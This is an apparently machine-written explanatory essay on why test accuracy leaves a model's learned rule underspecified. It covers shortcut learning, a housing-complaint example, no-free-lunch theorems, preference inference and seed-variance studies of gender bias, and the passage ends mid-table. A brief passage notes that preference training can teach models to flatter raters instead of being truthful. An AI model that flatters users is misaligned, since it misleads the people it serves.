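# Semantic generalisation, value alignment and bias sensitivity: what test accuracy leaves unknown about a model

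## What a test score measures and what it leaves open

To train a machine-learning model, developers collect inputs paired with the answers they want and adjust the model until its answers fit. They then test it on new examples, usually measuring success by accuracy, the share of test cases it answers correctly. A model can reach a very high accuracy while following a rule its developers never intended, because two different rules may give the same answer on almost every test case. The unintended rule shows only in the few cases where the two give different answers, or later, when such cases become common. Such a rule is a nuisance in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but in one that ranks job applicants or advises people on how to treat each other, it can be a prejudice or a value that nobody chose.

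### How a model learns and how developers test it

The training data are the examples a model learns from. Current chatbots are built on neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training changes the strengths of the connections between a network's units (the "weights") when the model makes mistakes. Developers train general-purpose models in stages. Pre-training runs the network through billions or trillions of examples and produces a broad "base model". Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for use in a hospital.

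Preference training fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair is marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 such pairs for each value they wanted a model to follow.

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured this on a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 88% right with no examples and 96% with three examples from the same dataset. With three examples from a different dataset of the same general kind, it got 86%. These scores do not show whether the gain reflects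 a better grasp of the meanings in question or just familiarity with how this dataset phrases its questions.

Developers usually test whether a model has learned anything beyond its training examples by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This is called a held-out test, and its examples come from the same source as the training data. It detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help with new ones. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test cases answered correctly, with every case counted equally.

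A held-out test cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on everything in the source of the training and test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to solve the problem: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on held-out pictures, which had the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the objects. Location here is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but is not what makes it right.

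*Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) argued that an image recogniser can generalise well, in a narrow sense, from superficial cues as long as training and test pictures share the same statistics. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) describe the same pattern for text in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year, while other researchers kept finding that models with excellent scores on held-out data relied on simple heuristics or stereotypes.

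Outside the laboratory, distribution shift reveals such a rule, because the mix of cases the model is used on differs from the mix it was trained and tested on.

### A worked example: complaints to a housing office

Suppose a city housing office wants a model to pick out urgent complaints from tenants. Staff have labelled several years of old complaints, and the developers hold out 10,000 of them for the test. The intended rule is that a complaint is urgent if it reports a danger to health. But most of the old complaints that report a danger are in formal English ("the boiler appears to be leaking carbon monoxide"), so the rule that a complaint is urgent if it reports a danger in formal English fits the labels about as well. Only 200 of the 10,000 test complaints report a danger informally, as in "theres black mould all over my lads room and he cant breathe right".

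Suppose one model has learned the intended rule imperfectly and another has learned the rival rule. The first makes 200 errors spread evenly over the file, with 4 among the 200 informal danger reports and 196 among the other 9,800 complaints. The second marks all 200 informal danger reports as not urgent and gets the other 9,800 complaints right. Both models classify 9,800 of the 10,000 complaints correctly and score 98%.

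The formula for aggregate accuracy shows how this can happen. Divide the test cases into groups, and write w for a group's share of all cases and a for the model's accuracy within that group (its subgroup accuracy). Then

aggregate accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the shares add up to 1. A group with a small share can have an accuracy of zero and hardly move the sum. For the rival rule the sum is 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. For the intended rule it is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.98, which is also 0.98.

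Then the office lets tenants complain by text message, and informal danger reports rise from 2% to 30% of the total, while both models stay the same.

| | Share in the test | Share after the change | Intended rule: accuracy | Rival rule: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers reported informally | 2% | 30% | 98% | 0% |
| All other complaints | 98% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| Aggregate, in the test | | | 98% | 98% |
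| Aggregate, after the change | | | 98% | 70% |

The rival rule's accuracy is 1 minus the share of informal danger reports, so it falls by one percentage point for each point that share rises. The intended rule stays near 98% because its errors are not concentrated in informal danger reports, the group that grew. Of the next 10,000 complaints, 3,000 are informal reports of danger. The model with the intended rule misses about 60 of them, and the model with the rival rule misses all 3,000. In the terms of Hupkes and colleagues, this is a covariate shift, because the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each complaint stays the same.

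These numbers are simplified. A real model that followed the rival rule would also make some scattered mistakes, and with a 2% error rate on the other complaints it would score about 96% in the test. Only a developer who had the better model for comparison would see from that score that something was wrong. Developers usually have one model and one score, and 96% looks fine. Experiments are needed to determine whether a single training procedure can produce either model, a condition called underspecification.

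The people who run a test often lack the information to compute subgroup accuracy. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) cites an analysis of 130 medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Of these, 93 were not assessed at more than one site, and 54 of those 93 were high-risk devices. Their published accuracy is an average over the patients at the test sites, and nobody can reweight it for a different population, though this is not evidence that the devices fail elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

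### Semantic generalisation

The tenant who texts about mould and the tenant who writes a formal letter about it are telling the office the same thing. A model that treats the two alike has generalised by meaning, which could naturally be called "semantic generalisation", but the phrase has no fixed definition in machine learning. Hupkes and colleagues define good generalisation roughly as the successful transfer of representations, knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. They sort the research into compositional, structural, cross-task, cross-language, cross-domain and robustness generalisation, with no "semantic" type. The word "generalisation" itself has two senses, since *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) also applies it to what learning produces, such as a concept or a rule.

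Psychologists were the first to use the term "semantic generalisation". In *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence*, Eilifsen and Arntzen (2021) describe how Riess paired a loud noise with common words, including "urn" and "surf", until the words alone changed the electrical response of students' skin. The response spread to "vase" and "wave", which are related in meaning to the original words but don't look or sound like them. It also spread to the sound-alikes "earn" and "serf". *Semantic Classical Conditioning and Brain-Computer Interface Control* reports that Razran, who conditioned people to salivate at words, also found transfer to synonyms but, unlike Riess, found none to sound-alikes. Eilifsen and Arntzen add that psychologists between 1930 and 1980 did not use the term consistently either.

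Scivetti and colleagues test whether models can distinguish sentences that share a grammatical pattern but differ in meaning. From "I brushed my hair smooth" a reader infers that the brushing made the hair smooth. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same pattern, but the burying did not make the scholars alive. OpenAI's o1 model answered 90% of the questions correctly on sentences of the first kind and 46% on the second, while people scored 90% and 83%. The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers ran o1, in a 2024 preview version, on only part of the data. They also reworded the first set of questions until human annotators agreed on 90% of them, so the human score on that set partly reflects the design. Still, the model's drop from 90% to 46% is hard to explain if it was relying on meaning throughout. It seems more likely that the model had tied one meaning to one sentence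 pattern.

Semantic generalisation can be defined as extending a lesson to new cases by the meaning that matters for the task, rather than by surface features that went along with that meaning in training. Which features count as surface features depends on the task. Formality is one when the task is to find dangers, but if the office wanted to sort its letters by style, formality would be the feature to learn.

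### Value alignment and bias sensitivity

Liu and colleagues follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach in defining values as standards that guide action. Developers write down the values they want a model to have in an alignment target, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Value alignment means that the considerations that guide a model's behaviour match those its developers or users want to guide it.

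The definition is about considerations because outputs alone can mislead. The two housing models give the same output on more than 9,600 of the 10,000 test complaints, and only one of them is going by danger to health. (Work on moral reasoning makes a similar demand under the name of moral competence, which requires acceptable outputs to come from the morally relevant considerations.)

Bias sensitivity is how much a model's output changes with an attribute, such as gender or dialect, that should make no difference to the case. To measure it in the housing example, one would rewrite a complaint in the other style, keeping the same facts, and see whether the verdict changes. It should hardly ever change if the model uses the intended rule, but it changes for every report of danger if the model uses the rival rule. This test requires first deciding which attributes should be irrelevant, and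 that depends on the decision being made. A tenant's language has no bearing on how urgent a gas leak is, but it does matter when choosing an interpreter.

"Bias" has two meanings in this field. Social bias is an unjustified difference in how a system treats groups of people. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to choose some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as all the assumptions a model incorporates, including the choice of architecture. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because data rarely narrow the options to one rule. In the stars-and-moons example, the researchers used a fully connected network. A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

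An inductive bias can lead to an unjust one. A learner may favour rules about word choice and spelling over rules about what a complaint describes. This inductive bias is not unjust in itself, but when applied to the housing office's files, it could produce a model that ignores tenants who write informally.

### Why the problem is worse for values

The housing office could in principle find out which complaints were urgent by sending an inspector to every flat. Questions of value often have no correct answers to check against. For example, reasonable people disagree about what a model should do when honesty and kindness conflict. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution is subjective even for simple pictures, and mostly impossible to formalise for complex problems. Gupta and colleagues describe evaluation as detecting differences between desired and actual behaviour, which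 presupposes that somebody has decided what is desired.

Liu and colleagues ask the easier question of which value prevails in a model's choices, leaving open which one should. They construct scenarios with exactly two possible actions, each recommended by a different value, and have a language model score which value the tested model's action supports. The results therefore depend on the scoring model's judgement.

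Liu and colleagues had to construct their scenarios because ordinary data contain few cases that separate one value from another. A truthful model and one that only tries to please give the same answer when asked for the capital of France, but their answers differ when the truth is unwelcome. Rokeach similarly observed that people's values show most clearly under challenge. To build the scenarios, Liu and colleagues formed pairs from 66 values in Anthropic's constitution, dropped pairs that were too similar, and generated conflicts for the remaining 2,029. After quality checks, 11,188 scenarios remained. The researchers also searched six public preference datasets for training material and found enough for only 49 of the 66 values. Their requirement of 4,000 clear-cut preference pairs per value, with no overlap between values, explains part of the shortage, but these datasets are among those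 people use to teach models how to behave.

If only one case in a thousand distinguishes a model that answers for a good reason from one that answers for a bad reason, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of containing no such case. When a test does include these cases at that rate, a model that gets them all wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

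## Theory: why data alone do not settle which rule is learned

A larger random test would include more of these rare cases, but only if the source of the data contains them. If the source doesn't, the learner's inductive bias determines which rule the model learns.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a learner must answer yes or no to inputs described by 20 yes/no features. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so after a million different, correctly labelled examples, 48,576 remain unseen. The examples don't determine the answer to any of these, so 2 to the power of 48,576 rules fit the examples perfectly. For any unseen input, exactly half of those rules give yes and half give no. A learner that only had to fit its examples would have no reason to choose either answer. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner therefore needs some bias to generalise at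 all.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this difficulty as a riddle in 1954. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald dug up in 2030. Holding back some of today's emeralds as a test can't distinguish the two rules, because those emeralds are also both green and grue.

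Goodman argued that "grue" seems like an artificial word with a date hidden in it only because of the language we start from. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, treat the riddle as a problem of describing induction. Even if we knew that extending past patterns into the future was justified, we would not know which pattern to extend.

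How well a held-out test can distinguish two rules depends on where its cases come from, because the rules' scores can differ by no more than the share of cases on which the rules disagree. In the housing example, the rules disagreed on 2% of cases in the test but 30% in use.

D'Amour and colleagues documented underspecification across many systems in 2020. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) use the term "underspecification gap" for the information that a model needs to perform as desired but the dataset does not provide. If the birds in a set of photographs always appear in natural surroundings, the label "bird" could refer to the animal or the background. A general preference for shape would not fix this, since colour may be the better guide for traffic signs. Teney and colleagues conclude that held-out scores cannot be used to pick the best model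 for shifted data without further assumptions.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a theorem about learning algorithms. In its simplest version, every input has one of two labels, all errors count equally, and the learner has seen some but not all of the possible inputs. Take an algorithm's error rate on the unseen inputs and average it over every possible labelling f, giving each labelling the same weight. For every algorithm A,

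average over all f of (error of A on unseen inputs) = 1/2

which is no better than guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. A learning algorithm is told whether six kinds are tasty and must predict the other two, which could turn out in four ways. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Its average error is therefore 1/2, and so is that of an algorithm that always predicts the opposite.

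The obvious reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Giving every labelling the same weight means assuming that the first six bowls carry no information about the other two. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, early critics pointed out that learning is impossible under this assumption, so it is unsurprising that all algorithms do equally badly.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he never advocated the uniform distribution and uses it only as a tool. He adds that knowing the real distribution is not uniform is not enough to choose an algorithm. His example compares cross-validation, which picks the candidate algorithm with the lowest error on held-back data, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the highest. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well, so even trusting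 held-out scores requires an assumption about the world, which Wolpert says nobody has formalised.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since Wolpert has given no good reason for weighting all problems equally. They defend cross-validation as a sensible way to choose among models that the user has already supplied. They accept a weaker theorem that needs no weights: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This is enough for the argument about rival rules. Some algorithms may be much better than others on the problems people care about, but their advantage comes from a bias that suits those problems.

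### Two features that always agree

The smallest case in which a bias determines which rule is learned has two features and two weights. A model predicts a number as y = a·x₁ + b·x₂. In every training example, x₁, x₂ and the correct y are equal. The prediction is therefore (a + b)·x₁, so every pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits perfectly. Held-out examples from the same source also have this property, so all these pairs fit them perfectly too.

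| Weights (a, b) | Prediction for x₁ = 3, x₂ = 3 | Prediction for x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (½, ½) | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (5, −4) | 3 | 11 |

For any perfect pair, the prediction is x₂ + a·(x₁ − x₂). The predictions of two models with different values of a therefore differ in proportion to the distance between the features, and can do so without limit.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Write m for the average of x₁² over the training examples. Half the average squared error is

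L(a, b) = ½·m·(a + b − 1)²

and its slope is m·(a + b − 1) with respect to a and exactly the same with respect to b. Each step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference a − b never changes. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal, and the only equal pair that fits is (½, ½). With a step size of 1/(4m), each weight goes from 0 to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, and so on towards 0.5. A start at (0.6, 0) would end at (0.8, 0.2) instead. If the developers wanted the model to use x₁ alone, it now makes an error whenever the features differ, and it has never had a training error that could correct this.

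The result also depends on the units. Suppose we record the second feature in units ten times smaller, so that its numbers are ten times larger. A perfect fit now requires a + 10b = 1. The slope for b is ten times the slope for a, so if both start at zero, b is always 10a, and training ends at a = 1/101 and b = 10/101. In the new case with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the second feature is now recorded as 10, and the model predicts 103/101, or about 1.02. It now relies almost entirely on the second feature, although the data contain the same information as before and the held-out score is still perfect.

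### Simplicity bias

Large networks tend to fit their data with simple functions. When several features predict the answer, they often use the one that is easiest to learn. Researchers call this simplicity bias. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) attributes it to the efficiency of gradient descent, which favours features that are easier to optimise, whether or not they still predict the answer in new conditions.

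In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace the simplicity bias mainly to the design of the network. They focused on the activation function, a small fixed formula that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used a program to search for better activation functions on more than 20 datasets. For classifying standard images, it found almost nothing better than ReLU. For tables of mixed data, predicting numbers and arithmetic puzzles, the new functions did better by letting the network learn more complex patterns. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also distinguishes between kinds of image task instead of treating the bias as useful for all of them.

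Teney and colleagues also tested shortcuts, using collages that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied on the digit, and it did no better than chance when only the photograph indicated the label. Changing only the activation function shifted the network's reliance towards the photograph, which is good evidence that the bias isn't an unavoidable effect of gradient descent. But with enough further training the networks returned to relying mainly on simple features, and all of them were small, so it is unclear how much control the method would give over a large model.

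What counts as simple also depends on the network. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) added a channel to colour photographs. A linear boundary, the simplest kind, could give the label from that channel alone. A fully connected network always used the added channel. Two convolutional networks used it only when its pattern lay in a direction that their architecture makes easy to learn. Otherwise they ignored it and used the photographs, although this solution was more complicated and had lower test accuracy. So a developer can't predict which feature a network will use just from which one looks simpler to a person.

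Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when the bias helps and when it harms. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

cost = L + N·d

where L is the length of the rule itself, N is the number of training examples, and d is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions require. A shortcut has a small L and a larger d. The intended rule becomes cheaper once

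N > (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (d_shortcut − d_intended)

Suppose the shortcut is 100 bits long and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while the intended rule is 1,000 bits long and wastes none. The preference then switches from the shortcut to the intended rule at 3,000 examples. With fewer examples, simplicity bias does harm because it favours the shortcut.

A preference for simple rules can help when a third rule is more complex than the intended one but predicts the training labels better by using details that won't carry over to new conditions. The learner then stays with the intended rule until there is enough data for the complex rule's better fit to outweigh its complexity. Adding data beyond that point makes the model less robust.

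Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images in which a network had to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy shortcut, and a set of watermarks at the edge was a complex one. The amounts of data at which networks changed features correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.976. However, the changes were gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch, and the features were cleanly separable, which is rare in real data. The theory also suggests why pre-training might help, since a network that has already learned the complex features from other data does not have to learn them from scratch.

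When the shortcut predicts the training labels just as well as the intended rule does, the formula's denominator is zero and the switch never happens. More data help only if they include cases in which the shortcut fails.

### Inferring what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that developers who want a model to serve people's values cannot learn those values from behaviour without making assumptions about how rational people are.

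1. Suppose an observer knows a person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation.
2. The policy results from two things the observer can't see, a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's mistakes).
3. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner may produce the same policy whatever the reward.
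4. The simplest combinations of planner and reward include absurd ones, so choosing the simplest does not recover what the person wants.

A woman buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Most people would say that she wants money and overrates her chances, or that she enjoys the anticipation. But her behaviour also fits the explanations that she wants nothing and buys tickets anyway, that she wants exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational, and that she wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice. An assistant that acted on the wrong explanation could do real damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function it can't rule out makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

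The fourth step is surprising because a preference for simplicity is the usual way out of no-free-lunch results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the policy can generate it in one short extra step, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The absurd explanations need only the policy and a few short instructions, so they are close to this minimum. A sensible explanation has to specify each of the person's biases and how strong it is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer, but they offer only informal arguments for this. They also have a proof that does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back gives an explanation in which the woman wants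 to lose money but behaves identically, and its program is almost the same length.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the sensible explanation the shortest. This is Goodman's point about "grue" and "green" again. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their claim still seems to hold for any ordinary language, since a language that favoured the right answer would have that answer built in.

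A more common objection is that people infer one another's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, which simplicity and observation alone could not have supplied. This reply implies that anyone who has those assumptions, including developers, can make the inference. But the assumptions are not the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that needs interpreting.

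Preference training makes an assumption of this kind when it treats the response a rater chose as the better one. If raters often choose flattering answers, they may value flattery or just have a weakness for it. Their choices fit both explanations, so training a model on those choices alone can't establish which is true.

### Tests on data from social systems

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees everything a person would do, while developers usually see a small, unrepresentative part of it. Nickel (2024) argues in *No Free Delivery Service* that this can make held-out testing invalid. He agrees that the test works without further assumptions when developers control the sampling and draw test cases at random from the cases they care about. His argument concerns passively collected data, such as ratings from users who chose what to watch, or text that people happened to publish.

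He calls a test valid if, with high probability, the gap between a model's estimated error and its true error is small across all the "possible worlds" that fit the data and the assumptions. For film ratings, a possible world is a complete table of what every user would think of every film. Suppose k numbers describe each user's taste, k matching numbers describe each film, and a rating is the sum of their products, so that the table has "rank" k. If k is 2 and a user has rated only one film, there is one equation for the two numbers that describe the user's taste, so the rating does not determine them, just as a + b = 1 did not determine the weights.

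The full condition is stricter. It involves removing every user and film with fewer than k ratings, and repeating this until no more drop out. Nickel proves that if any user or film drops out, some possible worlds agree on all the observed ratings but differ without limit on the others. If every world that fits the observed ratings is equally likely, no estimate from the data can then be trusted for the whole table, even one designed to correct for biased sampling.

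In social data most users and films have few ratings, so few meet the condition unless tastes are very simple. Using numbers matched to a dataset of book ratings, Nickel calculates that 58.8% of users have enough ratings at rank 10, 11.3% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. He also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings, and all of them matched the observed ratings almost perfectly. But for half of the unobserved ratings, the largest disagreement between tables was more than 77% of the whole range.

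How much this proves depends on several assumptions.

- **Equally likely worlds.** This is Wolpert's uniform weighting again, restricted to tables of low rank, and the same reply applies. Real ratings also have a lowest and a highest value, so the error cannot grow without limit. The MovieLens experiment avoids the assumption, but it shows only that very different tables fit, and some of those may be wildly implausible as accounts of human taste.
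- **Every user–film pair counts equally.** Few people need to know what a random user would think of a random film. Nickel accepts that a test can be valid for the kinds of cases the data came from, so the problem shrinks if the system will only ever meet those.
- **Rank.** In the book-ratings calculation all users have enough ratings at rank 8. The conclusion therefore depends on how complex tastes are, which the data can't establish on their own.
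- **No noise and no other information.** Noise in real ratings would make matters worse. On the other hand, a model that can read a film's description has more to go on than a table of ratings. This matters for Nickel's extension of the argument to language models, which treats knowledge as a table of true and false statements and which he did not test by experiment.

The theorem is thus weaker than its headline suggests, but its condition on the number of ratings is useful because developers can check it for each group of users. In MovieLens at rank 60, 67% of users listed as technicians met the condition, compared with 14% of homemakers. If tastes are equally complex in both groups, a single accuracy figure is a much weaker guide to how well the system serves homemakers. Nickel proposes collecting more ratings for the users and films that do not meet the condition, which developers can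 identify from the data they already have.

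## Repeated training: equal scores, different behaviour

In the two-weight example, the starting weights determined which rule the model learned. To test whether this also happens in large networks, researchers train the same model many times, keeping the data and the network's design fixed. They change only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, a number that determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. After confirming that the copies have nearly equal held-out scores, they compare them on stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

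D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, established this design by applying it to image recognition, medicine and language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out error. This does no harm if the models also behave alike outside the held-out data. They therefore check how much the models' stress-test scores vary, whether the held-out score predicts the variation, and whether the differences are systematic or noise.

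Their simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow each day at the rate

β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. It is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. But with the longer infectious period about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the shorter one less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the value of D at which the fitting started determined which forecast they got.

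### Structural and underspecified failure

Some models fail outside their test data because of a structural problem rather than arbitrary details. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so using the marks improves the held-out score. But the marks are missing when the network has to assess a lesion before any doctor has. The model with the best held-out score has to use this shortcut, so every well-trained copy should have the same defect.

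In an underspecified failure, the intended rule scores as well as the shortcut, and the data don't determine which one a copy of the model learns. Copies can therefore behave differently, and developers can require a better rule without losing held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of this in a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in different copies. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test.

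A failure shared by all copies need not be structural. The stars-and-moons network, for instance, would probably have been biased towards location with other seeds too, even though shape fitted the pictures equally well. Similar behaviour across copies is therefore not evidence against underspecification, although variation between them is evidence for it.

### Image recognisers and genetic risk scores

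D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image recogniser, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies had a held-out accuracy of 75.9% ± 0.11. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on far more images. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

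| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between the ResNet copies on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. On ObjectNet, accuracy varied only about twice as much as on ordinary images, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the test images differ from ordinary ones. BiT, a larger network trained on more data, scored higher than ResNet on every test, but its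 accuracy still varied between copies, and it varied more than ResNet's on images with changed contrast. For the distorted images, there was no clear correlation between a copy's ordinary score and its stress-test score.

In their genetic example, D'Amour and colleagues varied which variants went into a polygenic risk score, another arbitrary choice. Such a score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. People often inherit variants in clusters, so it is hard to tell from the data which variant in a cluster matters, and researchers usually pick one to represent the rest. The team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each with a different set of representatives. All performed about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British training population. Their performance varied far more on people outside that population, and the rank correlation between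 performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A standard method for picking representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the other population.

### Gender associations

The language experiments used BERT, a Google language model from 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained it five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. For the stress test, the researchers had each model rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. A model with no gender association for an occupation should rate both pairs about equally similar.

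For each copy, they then measured how closely the gap between the two ratings followed the actual percentage of women in each US occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the copies were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type.

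A copy's score on its task correlated only weakly with its gender association, with a rank correlation of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A developer who picked the most accurate copy would therefore be choosing its level of gender bias almost at random. High accuracy didn't require a strong gender association, so a developer who measured both could have chosen an accurate copy with less bias.

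The pre-training seed also affected bias. On the pronoun task, copies fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tended to have similar gender associations. The five pre-trained models also differed by 3.35 points on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. That was more than the gap between the top six models on StereoSet's public leaderboard in October 2020.

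Some differences between copies could be noise, especially in small groups. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, and accuracy seemed to vary more between copies within some skin types than overall. They then shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce. Only one of the four skin types they report varied significantly more than that (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence given four comparisons.

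*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates how much of the variation in scores between training runs comes from the particular examples in a test. It covers 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its copies did differ in quality. A spread in scores on one test is therefore not enough to show that the copies learned different things.

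### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pre-trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples, but the differences in how they generalised were too wide to be noise.

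They then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This assumption gives the right answer for some HANS pairs and the wrong answer for others. On the latter, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, while random guessing would give 50%. The table breaks these pairs down by grammatical construction. In each example, the second sentence does not follow from the first.

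| Construction | Example | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
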